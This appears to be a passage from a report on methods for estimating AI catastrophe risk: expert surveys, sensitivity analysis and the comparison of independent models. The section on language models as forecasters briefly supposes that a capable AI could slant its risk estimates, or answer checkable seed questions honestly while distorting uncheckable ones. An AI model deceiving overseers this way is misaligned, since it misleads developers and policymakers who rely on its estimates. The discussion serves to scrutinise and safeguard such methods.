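"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions" and gave the full definition further down. But a respondent could assign a 20 percent chance to a $100 billion loss and almost no chance to a million deaths. For some risks the financial threshold is not remote, since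 estimates of the annual cost of cybercrime already run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Different definitions of catastrophe probably explain much of the gap between this survey and forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, where a catastrophe meant an event that would kill at least 800 million people. A modeller who took "the probability of AI catastrophe" from one source instead of the other could change the result by a factor of sixty or more.

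The published figures are also means, and the experts disagreed most about the extremes. If a fifth of a panel says 80 percent and everyone else says 5 percent, the mean is 20 percent, a figure none of them gave. The 95 percent interval around the highest figure, from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, indicates how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the range of the risk itself.

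The panel was also not a random sample. Of the invitations the team could track, 20 percent led to a completed survey. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. People who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others do. The answer form could also have affected the ratings, because people tend to spread probability over whatever categories they see. For example, someone with no idea who divides 100 points equally among five levels gives "catastrophic" 20 percent.

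Combining the 18 figures as if the risks were independent would be a mistake, because the same event could fall under several headings. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent would give an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, but the study did not ask about the combined risk. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. The survey is more useful for finding out which risks specialists worry about than for setting a parameter in a risk model.

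### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They said a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. An insurer uses the frequency of similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The third way is subjective judgement, and they saw no reason for governments to defer to anyone's on this question.

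A good track record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, partly because ordinary scoring barely penalises errors about rare events. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster by the squared error. If an event has a true probability of 0.01 percent and a forecaster says 1 percent, the estimate is a hundred times too high, but the error adds only about 0.0001 to the expected penalty. Giving a fair coin a 60 percent chance of landing heads adds a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore get an excellent overall score while greatly exaggerating every small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that AI risk estimates are inflated, because people who fear the technology are more likely to study its dangers.

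One reply is that policymakers still have to judge the risk even if they refuse to use a number. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small enough to ignore, much as the American fuel-economy regulators once acted as if carbon emissions did no harm. Numbers also make disagreements easier to pin down, as Carlsmith argued. These are good reasons to ask experts for probabilities, but they don't show that the probabilities are accurate.

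Another reply is that some decisions don't need very accurate estimates. A precaution that is justified at a risk of 0.38 percent is also justified at 3 percent, so superforecasters and AI experts could both support it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that 0.38 percent has no firmer basis than 3 percent, and that the true figure might be lower than either. They preferred policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk, and thought governments need stronger grounds for measures that restrict people's freedom.

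Their criticism seems largely right about extinction, since the tournament's results so far give little reason to trust one side's long-run estimates over the other's. It applies less to the cyber models, which start from historical attack rates and look only a year ahead. But even these models' estimates for AI systems beyond today's come from the same kind of judgement, with no past frequency to base them on.

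### Asking AI systems about AI risk

Human experts are scarce and slow, so SaferAI used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate them for most of its scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that the model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. The model's estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts'.

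The model multiplies these quantities, so the differences compound. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 54 percent lower, the total is about a tenth as large. Some of the gaps between the two groups' totals were more than tenfold. A few high human estimates may explain part of the gap. The mean of the human results was above the range containing the middle half of them, as happens when a few extreme values pull up an average.

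The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because one language model played all five roles, so they shared the same training data and mistakes. They sometimes predicted a smaller effect from a more capable AI system, even though the rules of the exercise said that the more capable system could do everything the other could. The humans were more consistent in this respect, but they saw all the tasks at once, which may have helped.

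In a further check by Murray and colleagues, the language model estimated the effect of the same AI systems from two different benchmarks, and the answers were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. In an earlier comparison, its estimates aligned closely with those of one of two groups of human experts. Consistency is useful but doesn't establish accuracy, and the team accepts that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

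The wording of the instructions may also matter. The published prompts included a warning that the language model had been overconfident in the past, and a reminder that AI errors take time to fix and make an attack more likely to fail. A modeller could remove the reminder and rerun the two scenarios in which current AI seemed to reduce losses, to see how much of the apparent reduction was due to the reminder.

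Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper concern, that this procedure is circular because the system estimating the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled both roles. Its Cybench score helped to define "current" AI capability, and it then estimated how much harm attackers could do with AI at that level.

A language model learns about AI risk mostly from what people have written, so when it agrees with human experts, it may be repeating them. If those writings are wrong about what AI can do, its estimate will be too. A capable model could also slant its answers to influence how developers treat AI systems. Nothing in SaferAI's results suggests that this happened. Cautious instructions or overly narrow ranges could explain low estimates, though these would look much the same as deliberately lowered ones.

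The workshop participants did not want to exclude language models, because the alternative is often no estimate. Jackson and colleagues call for methods that combine the models with human oversight, and note that policymakers may trust human experts more even where the models forecast better. Using models from several developers would also help if the models have different faults.

Seed questions are another option, since a language model can answer hundreds of them cheaply. The organisers would need questions whose answers became known after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the model might remember the answers. Seed questions could expose an ignorant or overconfident model. They would be less effective against a strategic one, which could answer them as well as it can and distort only the estimates that nobody can check.

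## Sensitivity analysis: which assumptions drive the answer

Experts usually give wide ranges for a model's inputs, and modellers can't narrow all of them. *When All Models Are Wrong*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that in climate economics many small uncertainties multiply into a huge one. Ten independent factors, each known to within a factor of two, give a product known only to within a factor of about nine. Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the result is, and sensitivity analysis measures how much of that uncertainty comes from each input, so modellers can decide which to work on first.

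### One change at a time

The simplest method is to change one input, hold all the others at their usual values and see how far the output moves. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed papers from many fields. Of the 18 papers in economics and finance, eight changed one input at a time and five used a global method, which varies all the inputs together.

Changing one input at a time works well if the effects add up, but it can miss interactions completely. Suppose an attack does damage only if the attacker breaks in and the victim's backups fail, and neither happens in the base case. Changing either input alone leaves the damage at zero, so the analyst would conclude that neither matters. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, borrow a comparison with a scaffold made of ladders, which nobody should test by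 shaking one ladder at a time.

The method also leaves most combinations of inputs untried. Rescale every input to run from −1 to 1, so that the possible combinations fill a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time never leaves the sphere that just fits inside it. With two inputs, this is a circle in a square and covers 79 percent of the area. With ten, the sphere's share of the volume is

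π^5 / (2^10 × 5!) ≈ 0.0025

or a quarter of one percent. Saltelli (2016) calls this "total blindness" about how the model behaves when all its inputs can move. That is too strong for a smooth model whose inputs hardly interact, because the unexplored corners would hold no surprises. But an analyst can't tell whether a model is like that without trying some of the corners.

The dispute over the Stern Review shows the limits of changing one input at a time. According to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), the Review's model put the damage from unchecked warming at 5 percent of GDP for market effects alone, and at 11 percent with a rough value for harm to health and the environment. The estimate rose to 14 percent if the climate proved more sensitive, and to 20 percent with extra weight on harm to poor countries. Critics and defenders then spent several years testing such assumptions. *Uncertainty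 in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014) reports that Saltelli and d'Hombres (2010) judged these analyses too narrow to support the conclusions people drew from them, because they changed only one input at a time. A critic could show that the loss shrank at a higher discount rate, and a defender that it persisted under some other change, but neither result covers the range of plausible combinations.

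### Screening with Morris's method

The statistician Max Morris published a cheap global method in 1991. The analyst starts from a random combination of inputs, changes one of them by a step Δ, then changes the next without resetting the first, and so on until every input has moved once. Each step gives an "elementary effect":

EEᵢ = [Y(xᵢ + Δ) − Y(xᵢ)] / Δ

The analyst repeats this from several random starting points. An input is influential if its effects are large on average, ignoring their sign. If the effects vary a lot between paths, the input interacts with others or its effect isn't linear. In the example with backups, some paths would change the break-in after the backups had failed, so the break-in's effect would show up.

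With n inputs and r paths, the Morris method takes r(n + 1) runs of the model, so ten paths through a model with 51 inputs take 520 runs. The results show which inputs the analyst can drop, but not what share of the uncertainty each remaining input causes.

### Sobol indices and a worked example

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do give shares. The first-order index of input Xᵢ is

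Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

This is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xᵢ. The total-effect index is

STᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total effect of Xᵢ is the share of the output variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned the value of every input except Xᵢ. It includes every interaction involving Xᵢ, so an analyst can safely fix an input whose total effect is near zero. If the inputs are independent and the first-order indices add up to less than 1, interactions account for the rest of the variance.

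Suppose that a risk in dollars is the product of three independent factors, and that the base-10 logarithms of the factors have standard deviations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first factor is thus uncertain by about a factor of four in either direction and the others by a factor of 1.6. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent terms add:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44

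The first factor accounts for 0.36/0.44, or 82 percent, of the spread, and each of the others for 9 percent. Research effort should go to the first factor, unless it is much harder to study. If the logarithms follow normal distributions, the 90 percent range for the risk runs from a twelfth of the median to twelve times the median. Halving the first factor's standard deviation would reduce this multiple from twelve to about five, while learning both of the other factors exactly would only reduce it to about ten.

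The shares change if the analyst measures variance in dollars instead of logarithms.

| Measure | First factor | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, in logarithms | 82% | 9% |
| First-order index, in dollars | 62% | 2.5% |
| Total-effect index, in dollars | 94% | 21% |
| Borgonovo's delta, on either scale | 0.52 | 0.10 |

When the output is measured in dollars, the first-order indices add up to 67 percent of the variance. The other third comes from interactions, because an error in the second factor changes the dollar estimate far more when the first factor is high. The order of importance stays the same, but a reader who sees "62 percent" in one report and "82 percent" in another could wrongly conclude that the models disagree.

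Calculating the indices directly from their definitions takes about N × n² model runs, where N is the size of the random sample and n is the number of inputs. With 51 inputs and a sample of 10,000, that is about 26 million runs. A better sampling scheme needs N(n + 2) runs, or 530,000. Anderson and colleagues describe newer techniques that estimate the indices from an ordinary Monte Carlo sample without extra runs.

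### Borgonovo's delta

Variance is a poor summary of uncertainty when a few extreme outcomes dominate, as they often do in models of catastrophe. Sobol's division of the variance also breaks down when the inputs are correlated. Emanuele Borgonovo, one of the team that studied DICE, developed a measure that avoids both problems by comparing whole distributions:

δᵢ = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy]

Here f(y) is the density of the output when every input is uncertain, and f(y | Xᵢ) is its density once Xᵢ is fixed. The integral is the area between the two curves, which the analyst averages over the possible values of Xᵢ. Delta is 0 if the input and output are statistically independent, and it can't exceed 1. Taking the logarithm of the dollar output doesn't change delta, so the table has only one row for it. But the deltas of different inputs don't add up to 1, so a delta of 0.52 is not a 52 percent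 share. Analysts can also estimate delta from an existing Monte Carlo sample.

### Shapley attribution

The last method, the Shapley value, divides a change in risk among the factors that caused it. It comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who studied how players should divide what they earn together. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and quadruples their chance of success, raising expected losses from $10 million to $80 million. The extra attacks account for $10 million of the $70 million increase if the analyst adds them first, but $40 million if the analyst adds them second. The Shapley value averages over all possible orders, which gives $25 million for the extra attacks and $45 million for the higher success rate.

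Shapley values always add up to the total change, and two factors that contribute equally get equal credit. But calculating them exactly requires the model's result for every subset of factors, which means 16 results for four factors and more than a million for 20. If the model simply multiplies its factors, the calculation is easier on a logarithmic scale, where the order in which the factors change doesn't matter. In the example, the extra attacks get log 2 / log 8, or one third of the credit, and the better success rate gets two thirds. Statisticians also use Shapley values to divide up variance, which is useful when inputs are correlated.

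### Eight inputs of DICE, then all 51

Nordhaus tested DICE in 2008 by choosing eight inputs that earlier studies suggested were important and raising each one separately by one to six standard deviations. Anderson and colleagues point out that the ranking of the inputs depended on how much he raised them. The social cost of carbon started at $28 per ton of carbon (about $8 per ton of carbon dioxide). Raising climate sensitivity by one standard deviation increased it to $38, and raising productivity growth by one increased it to $36. At two standard deviations, productivity growth had the larger effect ($48, against $46 for climate sensitivity), and at three, climate sensitivity did ($53, against $51 for productivity growth).

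Emissions in 2105 rose from 19 billion to 104 billion tons of carbon a year as productivity growth increased by four standard deviations, but fell back to 25 billion when the increase reached six. An analyst who tested only the six-standard-deviation increase would have thought productivity growth fairly unimportant.

The team then varied the eight inputs together, using Nordhaus's probability distributions. A damage-function coefficient, climate sensitivity and productivity growth had the largest deltas for the social cost of carbon. The Sobol indices for pairs of inputs added up to 0.42 for the social cost of carbon and 0.61 for emissions, so a large part of the variance came from interactions that the original tests could not have detected. For example, climate sensitivity and the damage coefficient could strengthen or weaken each other's effect on emissions.

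Finally, the team ran the model 10,000 times, varying all 51 inputs by up to 10 percent above or below their standard values. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any of the five outputs the team examined, and only two were among the ten most influential for the social cost of carbon. The most influential was a parameter that governs how much capital contributes to economic output. Anderson and colleagues conclude that modellers should vary every input before deciding which to leave out.

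That seems right, but because the analysis varied every input by the same percentage, the ranking shows how strongly DICE reacts to each input and ignores how unsure scientists are about it. A range of 10 percent lets climate sensitivity vary only from 2.7 to 3.3°C, although the IPCC's likely range is still 2.5 to 4°C. The team got consistent results with ranges of 5 and 20 percent, but these also applied the same percentage to every input. The linear term in the damage function ranked joint last because its standard value in this version of DICE is zero, and 10 percent of zero is zero, so the analysis never varied it.

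The ranking of inputs also depends on which output is measured. The parameter η, from the formula for the discount rate, was by far the most influential input for total welfare but only nineteenth for temperature. Its influence on welfare is partly built in, because η helps define the scale on which DICE measures welfare. The value of η is also partly an ethical choice. Wilson and colleagues suggest doing more empirical research when an influential input is a poorly measured fact, and having users help choose its range when it reflects values.

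### How few parameters drove CovidSim

CovidSim is an agent-based model from Imperial College London that influenced the British government's response to the coronavirus in March 2020. It represents individual people who meet at home, at school and at work, and it has 940 input parameters. In 2021, researchers published a global sensitivity analysis of it.

A standard Sobol analysis of CovidSim's 940 inputs with a sample of 1,000 would take almost a million runs. The team instead worked with the model's developers to pick 60 parameters for exploratory tests, leaving out many that played no part in the simulations, such as those for vaccination. The sampling method added runs where an input seemed to matter, and the final analysis kept 19 parameters. The team ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, which differed in how contagious the virus was and how quickly the government imposed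 restrictions.

Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in cumulative deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other: the delay before infected people become contagious, the delay before cases isolate, and how far social distancing reduces contact. Interactions between parameters accounted for no more than 10 to 20 percent. The delay before people become contagious mattered most early in the epidemic and then faded, so an analysis of the final death toll alone would have missed its influence. *Sobols Method and the Dice Model* (Reed, 2012) similarly examines how the dependence between DICE's assumptions changes over time.

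This is encouraging for anyone with a large model of AI risk, since most of its parameters may hardly matter. However, the 880 parameters that the team never varied have no sensitivity index, so the decision to ignore them relies on the judgement of people who know the model.

The analysis also found that CovidSim magnified uncertainty. The relative spread of its output was about three times the average relative spread of its inputs in one scenario and twice in the other. In the stricter scenario, the mean number of deaths was almost double the 8,700 in Imperial's original report, and some runs gave five or six times the report's figure.

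Even these wide ranges did not capture the actual British death toll well. The team thinks the epidemic must have started earlier than the original report assumed, and that the scenario and the model's structure were major sources of error. Imperial's modellers had not claimed that their settings would match the coming months. Because the sensitivity analysis held the scenario fixed in each set of runs, more runs would not have revealed errors in the scenario.

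### The cyber models

Murray and colleagues are among the few AI risk modellers to have published a global sensitivity analysis. They used Shapley values to explain why expected losses change when attackers use AI, and Borgonovo's delta to explain why the estimates are uncertain. The two measures can rank factors differently. One factor might account for most of the increase in losses even though experts agree about its value, while another might cause most of the disagreement without changing much on average.

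In the Shapley results, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected more attempts to attract the police. The other three factors each contributed a lot in some scenarios and little in others. In top-level state espionage, all four factors fell at the October 2025 level of AI capability. Among the stages that make up the probability of success, gaining initial access to the victim's network was often one of those that AI helped most, but in some scenarios its probability fell.

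Each factor's share is a percentage of the total movement, counting falls as well as rises. The shares therefore don't measure the size of the change, and one factor can have a share of 80 percent even when AI makes almost no difference. This may partly explain why the shares were more extreme for current AI, which changed the factors less, than for the hypothetical system that solves every benchmark task.

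The deltas had a clearer pattern. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty about total risk, and fixing any one of them left most of that uncertainty in place. One good experiment would therefore not settle the estimate. If four independent factors each caused a quarter of the variance on a logarithmic scale, learning one of them exactly would reduce the standard deviation by only 13 percent.

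Some of this similarity may arise because each run uses a single expert's distributions, so a factor's value can reveal which expert it came from. If only one expert expects thousands of attacks, a run with thousands of attacks must also use that expert's other estimates. Fixing the number of attacks therefore changes the distribution of the other factors too, which raises the delta for the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues could separate the two effects by treating the choice of expert as an input with its own index. A high index would mean that the experts need to resolve their disagreements, and a low index would mean that each expert is unsure.

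### Indices depend on the ranges

A sensitivity index is only as reliable as the range assigned to the input. In the worked example, an overconfident expert might give the first factor a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.6. Its share would then drop from 82 percent to 33 percent, and the analysis would no longer single it out for research. Sensitivity analysis can therefore hide the worst gaps in knowledge if people underestimate them. This is a concern for the eight cyber scenarios that rely on a language model, because the model's ranges were often too narrow. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' distributions developed heavier tails as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, while the language model's distributions showed no clear pattern.

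Ranges based on data can also mislead. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues describe the formula that banks used to price bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. The formula depended on the correlation between defaults, which analysts had estimated from a short period of rising house prices. Anyone who varied the correlation within the range seen in those years would have concluded that the bundles were safe.

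Sensitivity analysis gives no index to an assumption that nobody has listed. The same authors say that this kind of analysis succeeds only to the extent that modellers have identified every source of uncertainty, which they can rarely prove. In the cyber models, the leak term, which represents routes to harm that the trees leave out, is fixed at zero, so it adds nothing to the measured uncertainty. The calculation also excludes how the modeller framed the question, so reviewers have to examine that separately.

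### A stable ranking

Jackson and colleagues propose sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute for validation against outcomes. If varying an input widely barely changes the result, an error in that input matters less. They also suggest testing whether Shapley values are stable, for instance by calculating them separately from each expert's estimates. If the factors rank in the same order each time, the model is at least internally coherent, and advice about which factor to tackle first doesn't depend on which expert supplied the estimates.

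Jackson and colleagues are clear that none of this shows the model is accurate. The worked example shows why. Its shares depend only on the spread of each factor, so if the median of the first factor were a thousand times too high, the estimated risk would be a thousand times too high as well, but the shares would still be 82, 9 and 9 percent. The ranking would look stable even if every expert made the same mistake.

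An unstable ranking is more informative because it shows that the experts disagree about how the harm arises, even if their totals match. Reporting only the average would hide this disagreement.

### Varying the structure

Analysts can extend the same methods to some structural choices by turning them into inputs. A switch can select between a damage function that uses the square of the temperature and one that uses the cube, or between exponential and superexponential growth in AI capability. The simulation draws a setting for the switch along with the other inputs, and analysts compute a sensitivity index for it.

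In the five-step chain discussed earlier, letting one hidden capability govern every step raised the risk more than ninefold. Suppose the structure of the three-factor model is uncertain by about as much, with two equally likely versions whose results differ by a factor of ten. A switch that selects between the versions has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, so including it adds 0.25 to the variance of 0.44. The switch accounts for 36 percent of the new total, which the original analysis left out, and the first factor's share falls from 82 to 52 percent.

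Setting the odds on the switch between model structures also takes judgement, and is often harder than setting the range of an ordinary parameter. Analysts who don't want to give odds can repeat the whole analysis under each structure and report where the rankings differ, much as the CovidSim team did with its two scenarios. Neither approach covers a structure that nobody has thought of.

Correlation between inputs is probably the most important structural assumption to vary in AI risk models. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.8 between the logarithms of the first two factors would widen the 90 percent range from a factor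 of twelve either side of the median to a factor of twenty. But modellers would have to estimate the correlation, and Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about such extra parameters can defeat the purpose of adding them.

### AI models without a global analysis

Other AI risk models have mostly had narrower tests. METR's criticism of the AI Futures Model and the five-year delay from switching to exponential growth each rest on changing a single parameter. Each result shows that one assumption matters, but not how it interacts with the rest of the model.

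Simulations with language models are harder to analyse, because each run involves thousands of slow and costly decisions. The insurance study's fourteen extra checks are far too few to estimate Sobol indices. Morris's method would be more realistic, since it needs only 55 runs for five paths through ten inputs.

The AI Safety Camp team calls a sensitivity analysis the natural next step for its model of pausing AI, but says it has lacked the time and suitable tools to do one. The model would be a good candidate because its equations run quickly and many of its inputs are guesses. The team says it would treat a result that depends on very precise settings as a sign of a modelling error. Its small model of a capacity and a limiter would fail that test, since a slight change in one rate makes growth continue forever instead of levelling off. But real reinforcing loops can behave this way, so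 a fragile result could also mean that the future of AI regulation is hard to predict.

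## Comparing independently built models

A sensitivity analysis covers only the model structures that one team has thought of. A second team working separately may think of others. If both models give similar answers, the result probably doesn't depend on choices peculiar to either team. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at their workshop that AI risk needs many models instead of one. One reason is that a model for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a threshold may be a poor one for comparing safeguards. They also argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions raises confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most.

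### The intersection of independent lies

The classic argument for comparing models comes from biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that no model can be as general, as realistic and as precise as possible at once, so every model contains artificial simplifications. A biologist with only one model can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed using several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to similar results, those results are less likely to come from the simplifications.

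In one of his examples, three quite different models all implied that species in an uncertain environment will evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. He also gave an example of agreement that meant little. Two models implied that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. Levins traced both results to the same feature of the equations, in which a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Real species may not behave like that, and adding predators can reverse the result. In

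dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

x is the population, r its growth rate, K the number that the environment can support, and p the rate at which predators remove animals. The population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if every model in a set is false, a conclusion they all imply may be false too. Levins answered in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) by dividing each model into a core that all the models share and a part that varies. If a result holds with every version of the variable part, and those versions cover the plausible alternatives, then the result follows from the core, though only observation can show whether the core is true.

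Agreement between independently built models is weaker evidence when the models share assumptions. Suppose three teams use different formulas to model cybercrime, but all assume that attackers succeed more often when AI systems score higher on a benchmark. All three models will then predict that higher scores lead to larger losses. Their agreement shows that the choice of formula doesn't matter much to this prediction, but it isn't evidence that the assumption about benchmarks is true.

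### When models share their errors

If n models are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.3, 24 models are worth about three independent ones, and no number of further models can raise that above 3.3.

Climate scientists have studied this problem more than anyone else. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research groups around the world run the same experiments and submit the results to a shared archive. According to RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, the basic idea is that a result is probably robust if different groups' models agree on it. But Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) pointed out that modellers relied on such agreement without systematically assessing how independent their models were.

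*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) compared how well 24 models simulated the climate of the twentieth century and found that the effective number of models was much smaller than 24. This was only partly because some models came from the same research centre, since there were similarities across the whole set. *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell) attributes such similarities to duplicated code and shared data, which can bias the average and make the sample look larger than it is. *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation* (Brands) found that models with similar atmospheric components often make similar errors.

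AI risk modellers could easily end up in the same position. They have few suitable benchmarks and a small pool of willing experts, and two teams that ask the same language model for estimates will both repeat its mistakes. They also talk to one another, and people behind both approaches compared in the workshop report helped write it.

Researchers disagree about how much independence is enough. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) concluded that agreement among the climate models of the time did not by itself justify significantly more confidence in a prediction. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that this depends on the question, and that agreement on a yes-or-no question can be good evidence even if the models are quite similar. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that annual losses do or don't exceed $1 billion, and each model gives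 the right answer 80 percent of the time. If three independent models all give "yes", the reviewer's probability should rise to 98 percent. If the three models are copies of one another, it should still rise to 80 percent, the same as with one copy alone.

Agreement helps much less in choosing between overlapping ranges. Estimates of $3, $4 and $5 billion all fall within both $1–6 billion and $2–20 billion, so their agreement doesn't favour either range.

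Dethier assumes that each model does better than a coin toss. This is reasonable for climate models, because scientists have checked them extensively against the present climate, but less so for AI risk models. A model that greatly overstates the number of attackers might estimate losses above $1 billion whatever the true losses were, and its estimate would then be no evidence that losses exceed that amount.

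### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a safety regulator separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. They received the same documents, visited the site once and could ask the staff questions. Six teams calculated probabilities, while the seventh counted how many independent failures would have to coincide for each accident to happen.

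The six teams' first estimates of accident frequency differed by factors of up to about 25,000. The organisers suspected that some of the spread came from misunderstandings about the plant, so they fixed several facts, such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries, and asked for new estimates.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | Same ratio, with common assumptions |
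|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A ship comes loose from its unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| A truck comes loose from its unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The teams had disagreed about the pipe mostly because they made different assumptions about its length and use. Their assumed lengths ranged from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year while others assumed it was always in use. The teams removed nearly all of that disagreement by adopting common assumptions, but this would have happened even if the agreed length had been wrong.

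The estimates for the truck's unloading arm stayed far apart because of one team, which divided the accident into four possible causes but found failure data for only one. It guessed the rest, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. For the bursting tank, the spread grew in the second round because another team's estimate rose more than 600-fold.

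Even close agreement could be misleading. Two teams gave the same frequency for a ship coming loose, 4.8 in 10,000 per year, because both multiplied eight deliveries by the same generic failure rate. Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, where each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams.

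The teams also disagreed about consequences. Their estimates of the distance at which gas from a ruptured ship's tank could still kill 1 percent of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Some of this spread reflected poor knowledge of how ammonia behaves on water, since estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 percent. Other differences arose because teams interpreted the wording of a scenario differently. For the large refrigerated tank, some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold it, and one assumed that 40 percent of the roof had broken. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty in the exercise.

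A later exercise suggests that the physics was not the main difficulty. Twenty teams received the same inputs for past gas-release trials and predicted the concentrations that instruments had measured (Gant, 2022). Some models did considerably better than others, but most predicted the concentrations well when given appropriate inputs.

All six ASSURANCE teams found the plant's risk unacceptable, even though their estimates of the number of people affected by accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year ranged from 20 to 2,000. Every estimate exceeded the Dutch limit of 10 that the organisers used, but the teams would have disagreed if the limit had been 200. The case was easy because the organisers had invented an unusually dense population around the plant.

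### Averages, weights and spreads

If models disagree, someone has to decide what to do with their results. Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian model averaging, which combines the models' probability distributions into one:

p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + wₖpₖ(y)

Here pᵢ(y) is the probability model i assigns to outcome y, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to the analyst's initial confidence in the model times the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome.

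Weather forecasters can check their models against outcomes every day. Suppose ten outcomes occurred, and one model had given each of them a probability of 80 percent while another had given each 60 percent. Together, the outcomes were (0.8/0.6)^10, or about 18, times as likely under the first model. An analyst who started with equal confidence in both would now give the first a weight of 95 percent. Jackson and colleagues note that forecasts averaged with such weights are well calibrated and have narrower ranges than the raw set of models.

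For AI catastrophes, the same formula would barely change the analyst's initial weights. If two models with annual risk estimates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent start with equal weights, ten years without a catastrophe would shift those weights only to 48 and 52 percent, and the averaged annual risk from 0.55 to 0.53 percent. Modellers could instead derive weights from outcomes that do occur, such as ordinary cyberattacks or the results of uplift trials, but they would have to assume that a model which predicts these outcomes well also predicts rare disasters well.

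Equal weighting avoids any claim about the models' skill, but it gives duplicated models extra influence. If one model puts annual losses at $100 million and another at $1 billion, the average is $550 million. Adding a slightly altered copy of the second model raises it to $700 million without adding new evidence. Weighting scenarios equally, instead of models, can make the problem worse. According to Wilson and colleagues, a 2018 report by the IPCC drew on 411 scenarios from only 10 integrated assessment models, so a team that submitted many scenarios could easily dominate a simple average.

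The remaining option is to report every model's result. This seems best for AI risk at present, because it doesn't hide the disagreement behind one number. The spread is not a confidence interval, however, since an error that all the models share can put the truth well outside it. A narrower spread is not always progress either, because modellers can always reduce it by copying one another. Jebeile and Barberousse (2021), in *Model spread and progress in climate modelling*, observe that the spread of climate models did not shrink over successive IPCC reports even though the models improved, and they consider independence more important than a smaller spread.

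### The same order with different numbers

Two models can agree about what would reduce a risk even if their estimates of the annual losses it causes differ tenfold.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual losses with no safeguard | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Reduction from safeguard 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Reduction from safeguard 2 | 30% | 25% |
| Reduction from safeguard 3 | 10% | 15% |

Both models rank the safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. It is also closer to what Levins had in mind, since he was willing to give up precise numbers for conclusions about direction and order. A ranking can survive large errors, such as one that multiplies every result by ten. With only three safeguards, though, two unrelated models would produce the same ranking one time in six by chance.

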